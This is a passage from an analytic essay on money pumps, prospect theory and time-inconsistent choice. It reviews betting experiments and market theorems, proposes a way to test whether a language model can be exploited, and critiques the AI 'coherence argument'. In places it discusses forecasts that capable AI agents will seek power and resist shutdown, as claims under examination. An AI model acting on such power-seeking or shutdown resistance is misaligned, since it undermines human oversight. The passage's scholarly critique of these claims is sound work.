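An experiment with 295 people removes the doubts about news and forecasts. Each bet had an even chance of winning or losing 50 cents. One group could take a single bet. A second could take up to 26 in a row and stop at any time. A third could also take up to 26, but first had to set gain and loss limits that they couldn't change.

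Of the people who set binding limits and then took the first bet, 84% had chosen a smaller loss limit than gain limit. On average, they planned to stop after gaining $7.99 or losing $4.20. By contrast, the people who were free to stop at any time were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

| Final result | Simulated from the binding plans | People free to stop at any time |
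|---|---|---|
| Loss | 48.6% | 35.8% |
| Gain | 39.5% | 48.1% |

The two columns come from different people, though participants were randomly assigned to the groups. The preregistered experiments in the 2020 draft, with 940 people, found the same pattern. The average participant in those experiments set a gain limit 3.81 times as large as their loss limit.

Heimer and colleagues also tested whether the shape of the final gamble was what attracted people. They offered 148 other people a choice between keeping their money, playing a single lottery with the skew of the typical plan, or playing one with the skew of the typical behaviour. About three-quarters took a lottery, and 77% of those chose the one that matched the plan. In another test, participants who were told that no plan could raise their average winnings were just as willing to start gambling as the rest.

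The experiment is good evidence of time inconsistency, but nobody in it was pumped. Because the bets were fair, even someone who broke every plan lost nothing on average. But people did swap a pattern of gains and losses they liked for one they liked less. In Heimer and colleagues' simulations of prospect-theory agents, this left a naive agent worse off by the equivalent of up to twice the stake of one bet, or $1.

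### Partial awareness

Of the 99 people who could bind themselves to a plan, 94 took the first bet. Among those who couldn't, the share was 13 percentage points lower. Some people apparently knew they wouldn't keep to a plan and declined the first bet, as a sophisticated agent would.

People offered only one bet were at least 20 percentage points less likely to gamble than people who could take 26 bets without binding limits. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 33 in every 100 people would have refused a single bet but started gambling when they could commit to a plan for 26. Without commitment, 13 of those 33 would have stayed out. This suggests that at most about two in five of the people who needed a good plan to make gambling attractive were put off by being unable to commit to one.

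Even the people who wanted limits seem to have misjudged how well limits would work. In a further experiment, 149 people set their limits and then learned whether the limits were binding. Those with non-binding limits were just as willing to start betting as those with binding ones, but 80.7% of those who reached a non-binding limit ignored it and took more bets. A fully sophisticated agent would see little value in a limit it could ignore.

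A broker can profit from this "illusion of commitment", as Heimer and colleagues call it, by offering limits that clients can change. The limits reassure people who would otherwise not have traded, but do little to stop them once they start. Heimer and colleagues worry that a European rule could have a similar effect. It requires investment firms to warn clients when their portfolio has fallen by 10% since the start of the quarter. Clients may take more risk because they expect to act on the warning, and then ignore it.

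Asking the question differently did more to bring people's choices into line with their plans. After the first bet, the experimenters asked 160 people to state the most they were willing to gain or lose in total, including its result. These people had the same choices as anyone deciding whether to continue, but they again chose to stop sooner after losses than after gains. They behaved much like resolute agents, though nobody had asked them to remember or keep a promise. At least part of the reversal seems to come from considering the next bet but not the final total.

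### What competition prevents

A trader can run a pump only if nobody makes the victim a better offer. In the ticket swap, the outsider profits only if the agent pays $700 to exchange its gamble for the original $3,000. But the gamble is worth $3,200 on average, so a rival could offer $3,100 in cash for it. The agent would accept, and the outsider would lose the $700 fee.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, illustrates the same protection with apples. Someone who wrongly believes that an apple will save their life values it at $10 million but still pays the ordinary price, because many shops sell apples. If they believe that only apples from one farm will work, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge them far more.

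Laibson's formal example concerns an agent with present bias, which gives today's consumption extra weight. It has three units to consume today, two tomorrow and one the day after. It values this plan at

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts it consumes on each day. Today, it wants equal amounts on the two later days. But when tomorrow comes, it will want twice as much that day as on the last, and it doesn't foresee this. The table shows what happens when it trades with a single trader and when it trades in a competitive market:

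| Stage | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day one | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day two | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader makes offers that the agent considers just good enough to accept. After two trades, the agent has less to consume on every day, and the trader has gained about a third of a unit. When traders compete, the agent can exchange a unit on one day for a unit on another. It still changes its mind, but it ends up with the same consumption it started with.

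If prices stay the same, an agent that trades at market prices can't end up with less of everything, because its trades don't change the total value of what it owns and a bundle with less of everything is worth less. If prices can move between trades, the agent might buy high and sell low, so a general result needs a further argument.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that consumers with time-separable preferences never make a sequence of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, provided the market is competitive and in equilibrium. Preferences are time-separable when what a consumer has on one day doesn't affect how much they value consumption on another. The result holds even if consumers have false beliefs about their own future behaviour.

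Trading costs weaken this protection. In an earlier version of the work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that such costs make pumps plausible, but only against people who mispredict their own behaviour. The protection also depends on the assumed preferences. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, note that consumers with changing tastes are generally open to money pumps. They show that these consumers are nevertheless safe if naive and sophisticated planning lead to the same choices, and a single set of unchanging preferences could explain those choices. Their setting contains no risk.

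The theorem may not cover prospect-theory agents. An agent can value each day's consumption separately and still weight one outcome of a gamble according to the chances of the others. That weighting makes it change its mind in the $3,000 game. There may also be no equilibrium for the theorem to describe, as Azevedo and Gottlieb found for firms selling skewed gambles. One rival is still enough to spoil the ticket swap, but that is weaker protection than the theorem would give.

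Even where the theorem applies, competition can leave someone worse off. Suppose a sophisticated agent with Laibson's preferences starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of consumption over three days. It would like to keep them, but it knows that tomorrow it will trade away some of the last day's consumption. It therefore consumes more today and ends up with 3, 2 and 1. On each day, it would have preferred the original amounts. But it gained half a unit today in exchange for half a unit on the last day, so it hasn't been pumped.

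Competing firms may also have no reason to teach people about their mistakes. In another of Laibson's examples, banks earn money from fees that naive customers don't foresee. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 to run, half of its customers are naive, and each naive customer pays $80 in fees. Competition brings the price of opening an account down to $60, so the bank makes no profit:

| Customer | Opening price | Fees or effort | Total |
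|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $60 | $80 in fees | $140 |
| Sophisticated | $60 | $10 of effort to avoid fees | $70 |

An honest rival could charge $100 and explain the other bank's fees. But once customers understand the fees, they can avoid them and pay $70 at the old bank, so the rival can't attract them. Naive customers keep losing $40 each, and the money goes to the sophisticated customers.

We can infer little about people's preferences from a lack of visible money pumps. If competition stops pumps against many kinds of consumer, we would see few of them even if the preferences that would allow them were common. Laibson describes the opposing argument, that pumps are rare in practice, so these preferences must be rare too.

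### Testing a language model

Some of these limits on pumping could be weaker for a language model. A trader can rarely learn exactly what a stranger will pay, but anyone with access to a model can test an offer on thousands of copies of it and adjust the price until most accept. A model that starts each conversation with no memory of the last one also can't learn from its losses the way Chu and Chu's participants did. Competition could still protect the model, provided it has access to rival offers.

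A model's answers to separate questions about gambles aren't enough to show whether it is open to a dynamic pump. A model that shows the common ratio effect across separate conversations might still keep to a plan to gamble in the $3,000 game after passing the first stage, as a resolute agent would.

The experimenter could find out by comparing the model's choice after the first stage with a binding choice made before it. The experimenter could then test whether the model is naive or sophisticated by announcing the $40 and $700 swaps in advance. A naive agent would pay both fees. The model would also need something to lose, such as part of a budget it needs for a later task. Otherwise, its choices would only be stated preferences.

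Each version would need many runs, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it chooses at random, picking the gamble 60% of the time both before and after the first stage. It will plan to gamble and then take the safe money in 24% of runs (0.6 × 0.4), which looks like a reversal, but it will make the opposite switch equally often. Only a clear difference between the two rates would suggest that its preferences change in a direction a trader could exploit.

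## Does avoiding exploitation require expected utility?

An experimenter could find out whether a language model pays the $40 and the $700 by making it the offers. Some writers on AI think they can predict the answer for far more capable systems without running the test. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces their reasoning to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It is usually known as the coherence argument:

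1. Someone could exploit any agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Nobody will be able to exploit highly capable agents.
3. So highly capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.

The agents don't have to calculate anything, as long as their choices fit expected utility maximization. People who use the argument usually add that its conclusion helps predict what these agents will do. According to EJT, they typically predict that the agents will gather power and resources and resist attempts to shut them down.

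Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the idea with fruit. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, and has lost three apples for nothing. Her trades don't fit any fixed exchange rate. If an agent never wastes fruit like this, we can describe it as giving each kind of fruit a consistent value.

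Nothing in Alice's market is uncertain, though, so a prospect-theory agent with a fixed reference point could trade fruit at consistent rates and still give a 1% chance more than five times its proper weight. For this agent, the argument depends on the independence axiom.

### Gustafsson's argument for independence

Green's theorems already show that a trader can exploit a naive agent that violates independence, given a suitable risky starting position. To say anything about capable agents, the argument needs a pump that also works on agents with foresight. Gustafsson has one for any agent that prefers A to B but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. In the $3,000 game, A is the $3,000, B is the 80% chance of $4,000, and C is nothing. The agent there paid a trader $45 to withdraw an offer. The general version goes like this:

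1. The agent holds the mixture of B and C. A trader announces that if the draw produces B, the agent may exchange it for A.
2. Before the draw, the trader offers to cancel this exchange for a small fee.
3. The agent predicts that it would make the exchange, because it prefers A to B. If it doesn't pay, it will in effect hold the mixture of A and C.
4. It prefers the mixture of B and C by enough to cover a small fee, so it pays.
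5. It now has what it started with, minus the fee, whatever the draw produces. It could have kept its original mixture for free by refusing both offers.

An agent can also violate independence by preferring A to B while being indifferent between the two mixtures. Gustafsson deals with this case by making A slightly worse, say by a cent. If the reduction is small enough, the agent still prefers A to B but now strictly prefers the mixture containing B, so the same pump works. Unlike the basic pump, this extension assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and that a worse prize makes a mixture worse.

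Paying the fee ends the trader's offers, so the agent doesn't have to trust its own judgement after a mistake. But Gustafsson also assumes separability, the principle that past risks shouldn't affect later choices. Machina and McClennen both reject this principle.

Another assumption matters more for AI. Gustafsson holds that if some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. This may be reasonable in a theory of rationality, but it is no use for forecasting, because an agent that would pay a trader $45 loses nothing if it never meets that trader.

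The coherence argument needs continuity as well as independence, but for continuity Gustafsson finds only "almost a money-pump argument". Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. They will pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk, but they do get a lower risk in return. Gustafsson also describes an agent that violates continuity but that nobody can lead to a sure loss. It always minimises the chance of the worst outcome and considers the next worst only to break ties. So not every violation of continuity is exploitable, but this doesn't help the prospect-theory agent, which satisfies continuity.

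### Buchak's reply

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility closely resembles cumulative prospect theory, except that it treats gains and losses alike and Buchak defends it as rational. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she answers an objection from Briggs about an agent called Rhoda, who gives weight p² to a probability p of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The pessimist who sold a position for $198 and bought back part of it for $249 weighted probabilities in the same way.

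The objection uses Allais's prizes. Rhoda can have $1 million for sure or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose $1 million is worth 100 to her and $5 million is worth 200. She values the gamble at 99.01, so she takes the sure million.

Suppose someone offers to pay Rhoda $100 to learn, before she chooses, whether the 89% event has happened. If it has, she gets $1 million whichever option she chooses. If it hasn't, the gamble becomes a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, which she values at about 165, so she will gamble. Rhoda foresees this and turns down the offer. She ends up with $1 million, although she could have accepted the information, chosen the million anyway, and had $100 more.

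Buchak replies that this better plan may not have been available to Rhoda. Paying full price for a baseball ticket isn't a mistake if you don't have a coupon. On one view, a person is a series of momentary selves, each of which can make only its own choice, so no single self can choose to learn the news and then take the million. The selves are like two players who each respond sensibly to the other but end up with one result when both would prefer another. The result is unfortunate, but neither player is irrational. On the other view, a person is a single agent over time, so the plan is available, and Rhoda should be resolute and follow it. Buchak accepts that a naive Rhoda would be irrational.

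Gustafsson rejects a similar comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoners want different things, whereas an agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout and ought to be able to coordinate with itself. This is a good answer when the preferences are cyclic, but it is less convincing here. The earlier Rhoda wants her later self to take the million, and the later Rhoda wants to gamble. They disagree because the later Rhoda has more information, although both follow the same rule.

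The forecast about AI doesn't depend on whether any of Rhoda's selves is to blame. She misses out on $100 either way, just as the sophisticated agent in the $3,000 game still pays $45. If capable agents don't lose money like this, only the resolute version of Rhoda could be a capable agent.

### Many small risks

A resolute agent can come close to maximising expected utility even if its weights are far from linear. Suppose Rhoda values money linearly and can take an even bet to win $120 or lose $100. The bet gains $10 on average, but she values it at −$45 and refuses. If she expects n such bets and chooses one plan for all of them, she values taking them all at approximately

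10n − 62√n

The average gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the spread of possible results grows only with the square root of that number. Rhoda accepts the plan once it includes about 39 bets. With 1,000 bets, she values it at about $8,000, or about 80% of the $10,000 average gain. With 10,000 bets, she values it at 94% of the average gain.

So a resolute agent that treats its life as a single plan may be hard to tell apart from an expected utility maximiser if it mostly faces small, independent risks. The two would still choose differently when facing large one-off risks or long shots. For example, the 1992 agent would pay up to $118,000 for a bundle of 1,000 one-in-a-million tickets, more than three times the bundle's average payout.

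### Staying safe without being consistent

In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden challenge the coherence argument more directly by proving that inconsistent behaviour can still be invulnerable. The result holds even when the behaviour must also satisfy "maximal opportunism", which, as its name suggests, concerns making use of opportunities to gain. They derive a consistent ranking of options and the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, only after adding two more conditions.

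A simple rule can protect a naive agent with the 1992 weights from exploitation. The agent remembers its starting position and refuses any trade that would make it certain to end up worse off than if it had refused every offer.

In the ticket swap, this agent pays $40 for the gamble because it might win $4,000. If it passes the first stage, it refuses to pay $700 to swap back, because swapping would leave it with $2,260 for certain instead of the $3,000 its original ticket would have paid. In the long-shot pump, it refuses to sell its ticket for $55.27. After every trade it accepts, at least one possible outcome still leaves it no worse off, so no trader can lead it to a sure loss.

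The agent is as time-inconsistent as before. In the original game with no trader, it still plans to gamble and then takes the $3,000. Like a committed agent, it still loses on average when it keeps its long-shot ticket. The rule also sometimes makes it refuse a trade it would now like to make, which Gustafsson would call irrational. But this agent is consistent with a forecast that capable agents won't suffer sure losses.

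### What the theorems prove

EJT goes through the theorems that people cite for the coherence argument. None of them proves that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy:

| Theorem or argument | Conclusion | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Agents that satisfy certain axioms maximise expected utility | Any link to exploitation |
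| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Preferences and exploitation |
| Complete class theorem | An undominated policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

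The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that it does, but it doesn't determine which probabilities the agent must use. For example, the buyer's choice to pay $26 for a 1% chance of ending up $1,000 ahead isn't dominated, and an expected utility maximiser who values money linearly would make the same choice if they thought the chance was 2.6%.

EJT concentrates on completeness. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, even if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because if you were indifferent, the dollar would make you prefer the egg. An expected utility maximiser can't have preferential gaps.

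A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering you the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. You might accept both offers, but your preferences don't require you to. EJT suggests preventing the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option you turned down earlier. If your strict preferences are transitive and you can foresee the offers, this rule never makes you act against a preference, because it also forbids everything you like less than a forbidden option.

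A prospect-theory agent gives every gamble a number, so its preferences have no gaps, and following the rule can require it to act against what it wants at the time. In the $3,000 game, suppose the agent refuses to pay the $45. It has turned down a 20% chance of $4,000 minus the fee, which it prefers to a 25% chance of $3,000. The rule then forbids it to take the $3,000 later, but by then it wants the money. Following the rule here takes resolve, with all the problems that involves.

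### Replies to EJT

Some comments below EJT's post are about the word "theorem". One commenter compares the title to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because real elections might not meet their assumptions. This is a fair complaint about the title, but EJT can accept it and still point out that the argument needs assumptions nobody has proved.

The same commenter asks for an example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggests three possibilities: a complete ranking might take too much computation, the system might copy the gaps in human values, or its developers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

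A better objection is that an agent following EJT's rule will come to look as if its preferences are complete. Each choice limits its later ones, so after enough choices an observer might see a consistent ranking. EJT answers that whether the preferences look complete depends on what they are about. Someone who keeps paying to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if they care about flavours, but not if they care about the sequence of swaps. We have to decide which of these the agent cares about before we can predict its behaviour, and once we have, that behaviour can show that its preferences are incomplete.

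Philosophers have recently tried to use weaker assumptions. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) consider agents that prefer known odds to unknown ones. Suppose a coin is fair and an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Such an agent would rather bet on heads than on red, and on tails than on black.

Suppose the agent will learn whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on red does, and likewise for tails and black, so the agent is indifferent within each pair. If they don't match, heads wins exactly when black does, and tails wins exactly when red does, so choosing heads over red is the same as choosing black over tails.

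If the agent would still prefer heads to red after a mismatch, it must also prefer black to tails. Its original preference for tails over black will then disappear or reverse, no matter what it learns. If it wouldn't prefer heads to red after a mismatch, its original preference for heads over red will disappear or reverse, no matter what it learns. Either way, the agent knows in advance that it will lose or reverse one of its preferences. Elga and Gustafsson argue that anyone who can foresee such a change is open to a money pump.

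The $3,000 game has this pattern too, because the agent's preference for the gamble reverses if it passes the first stage and disappears if it fails.

The argument doesn't require an agent to trust its own judgement after an irrational choice, and it works for many theories at once. It does assume complete and transitive preferences, although Elga and Gustafsson cite forthcoming work in which Gustafsson argues again that incomplete preferences are exploitable. It also assumes that the agent's choices don't depend on what would have happened in cases it has ruled out. Elga and Gustafsson call this undemanding, and it seems so for lottery tickets. If your number can only be 5 or 18, you don't care what the ticket would have paid on 200. But Machina's agent does care about what would have happened in ruled-out cases, and EJT's rule also makes choices depend on the past. Both sides can agree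 on the mathematics and still disagree about whether a capable agent could choose this way.

### When exploitation is worth avoiding

A capable agent might not bother to remove its violations of the axioms, even if someone could exploit every one. To exploit them, a trader has to know the agent's preferences, control the timing of the draws and keep rivals away. *Money pumping* distinguishes strong pumps, which a trader can repeat immediately, from weak ones, which pay only once for each set-up. The long-shot pump is strong, but the ticket swap is weak because it needs a new game each time. If only one game in 1,000 comes with a trader who charges $45 to withdraw an offer, protection against that trader is worth 4.5 cents per game.

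Protection from exploitation also takes computation, and Yudkowsky concedes in Arbital's essay that perfect coherence usually requires too much of it in complicated problems. He adds that a powerful AI might still look coherent to people because they couldn't spot its remaining mistakes. That would protect the AI from human traders, but not necessarily from other AI systems.

Linear weights also have a drawback by the agent's own standards. Suppose a prospect-theory agent is designing its successor. A successor with linear weights would turn down the $26 ticket, which the agent would buy. The agent therefore has a reason to give the successor its own uneven weights, unless it expects the successor to lose too much to money pumps.

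Consistent preferences don't protect an agent from most of the ways people take advantage of each other. Fraudsters lie, employers use their bargaining power, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. An expected utility maximiser that believes a seller's false claim about the odds can lose everything. An agent might do better to spend its time learning to spot false claims than making its preferences consistent.

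Companies seem to have made this sort of trade-off. They face strong competition, but many boards decide by majority vote, which Gustafsson notes can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose one director ranks three factory sites A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Boards still vote, presumably because these cycles are hard to exploit and voting has other benefits.

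### What training would teach

The best reason to expect capable agents to avoid exploitation is that training and competition discourage losing trades, even if the agents don't care about the axioms. Developers can train an AI system on long tasks and reward it for the final result. If it swaps tickets and then pays to swap back, it gets a lower score, and training makes this behaviour less likely. Competition has a similar effect, because customers won't keep using a system that loses their money. People in Chu and Chu's experiment changed their answers after a few losing trades, and an AI system can get far more practice than they did.

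This is a good reason to expect training to remove reversals that are both costly and common. But a system could learn to avoid them in several ways. The table shows the average results for an agent that starts with the 1992 estimates and a fixed reference point and learns at most one new habit. In the second column, the agent owns the chance of $4,000. The trader will offer $3,000 for it after the first stage, unless the agent pays $45 to cancel the offer. In the last column, a different seller charges $15.80 for a 1% chance of ending up $1,000 ahead.

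| What the agent learns | Swap for $40, swap back for $700 | Offer of $3,000, or $45 to cancel | 1% ticket for $15.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (naive) | −$215 | −$50 | −$6 |
| Foresight | $0 | −$45 | −$6 |
| Resolve | +$10 | $0 | −$6 |
| To avoid this trader | $0 | $0 | −$6 |
| Linear weights | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent can prevent losses to the trader by sticking to its plan, weighting probabilities linearly or avoiding the trader. Avoiding the trader is probably the easiest to learn, but it would fail as soon as someone new offered the same deal. Training favours linear weights over the other two only because of the lottery ticket, which isn't a money pump. The pressure towards expected utility therefore comes from average losses rather than exploitation.

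Whether average losses matter depends on what developers reward. Suppose they train 100 agents, give each one $1,000 and copy only the richest, choosing at random if there is a tie. If nobody gambles, each agent has a 1% chance of being copied. If one agent pays $26 for a 10% chance of $100, it loses $16 on average, but its chance of being copied rises to 10%. Agents trained this way would learn to buy long shots.

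Selection can also favour growth. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that agents can give up independence without becoming exploitable, and offers to replace expected utility with ergodicity economics, which bases the value of a gamble on how an agent's wealth changes over time. Suppose each round has an even chance of raising the agent's wealth by 50% or cutting it by 40%. The average change is a gain of 5%, but one win and one loss leave the agent with 90% of what it had. An agent that wants long-run growth refuses the gamble. An expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility also refuses it, so refusing doesn't require violating independence. In settings like this, selection for growth would support the coherence argument's conclusion, but again without a money pump.

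### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Even if the argument succeeded and we knew that an AI system would act as if it maximised expected utility, we couldn't predict anything from that alone. For example, the naive agent that pays $40 to swap tickets and $700 to swap back is maximising expected utility if it gets a utility of 1 from making exactly those payments and 0 from doing anything else.

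There are less artificial ways to do this. Buchak discusses one proposed by Richard Pettigrew, who treats the same prize as a different outcome when it comes from a different gamble. Suppose Rhoda faces a gamble with three possible outcomes. Her rule multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that depends on its rank, and Pettigrew moves this factor into the utility:

| | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome |
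|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rhoda's utility | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Factor | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| New utility | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

The expected value of the new utilities is 4.14, the same as Rhoda's own rule gives. But the best outcome now has the lowest utility. Subtracting 5 from each of the original utilities wouldn't change any of Rhoda's choices, but the new utilities would become −3.4, 0 and 0.4, and the best outcome would again have the highest utility. Buchak concludes that these numbers don't measure anything recognisable in Rhoda's preferences.

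The coherence argument has content only if we restrict what counts as a different outcome. Gustafsson does this by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. But to predict an AI system's behaviour, we need to know what it cares about, and we have to learn that from its training and behaviour. If it cares only about final amounts of money, the claim that it maximises expected utility is informative, because it rules out the reversal in the $3,000 game.

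Predicting whether a system will seek power or resist shutdown requires even more information about its goals. An agent that gets a utility of 1 if someone switches it off by noon, and 0 otherwise, maximises expected utility without resisting shutdown. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, coherence doesn't determine what an agent should value.

### Which agents remain

An agent that evaluates gambles one stage at a time keeps to its plans, but it values a 20% chance of $4,000 at $868 when the gamble has one stage and $558 when it has two. If it owns the two-stage gamble and has no choices left to make, it will pay up to about $135 to hear both results at once, even though this can't change whether it wins. The fee is a sure loss if the agent cares only about money, but if it also cares about how it hears the news, it is paying for something it wants.

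In the next table, every agent cares only about money and has a fixed reference point. Each faces a trader who knows its preferences, announces every offer, controls the timing and has no rivals. Every agent except the last has the 1992 weights.

| Agent | Can the trader cause a sure loss? |
|---|---|
| Naive | Yes, $740 or $40 in the ticket swap |
| Foresees its choices but slightly misjudges its own weights | Yes, about as much as a naive agent |
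| Foresees its choices correctly | Yes, up to about $50 per game |
| Works one stage at a time | Yes, up to about $135 |
| Resolute, or bound by a device that nobody can undo | No |
| Naive, but keeps a ledger | No |
| Expected utility maximiser | No |

The prospect-theory case therefore rules out agents that weight probabilities unevenly, ignore past risks, and have no other rule to stop them from completing a losing series of trades. Accurate foresight makes their losses much smaller but doesn't eliminate them. The case doesn't rule out the resolute agent or the ledger keeper, though both will still pay $15.80 for a ticket worth about $10.
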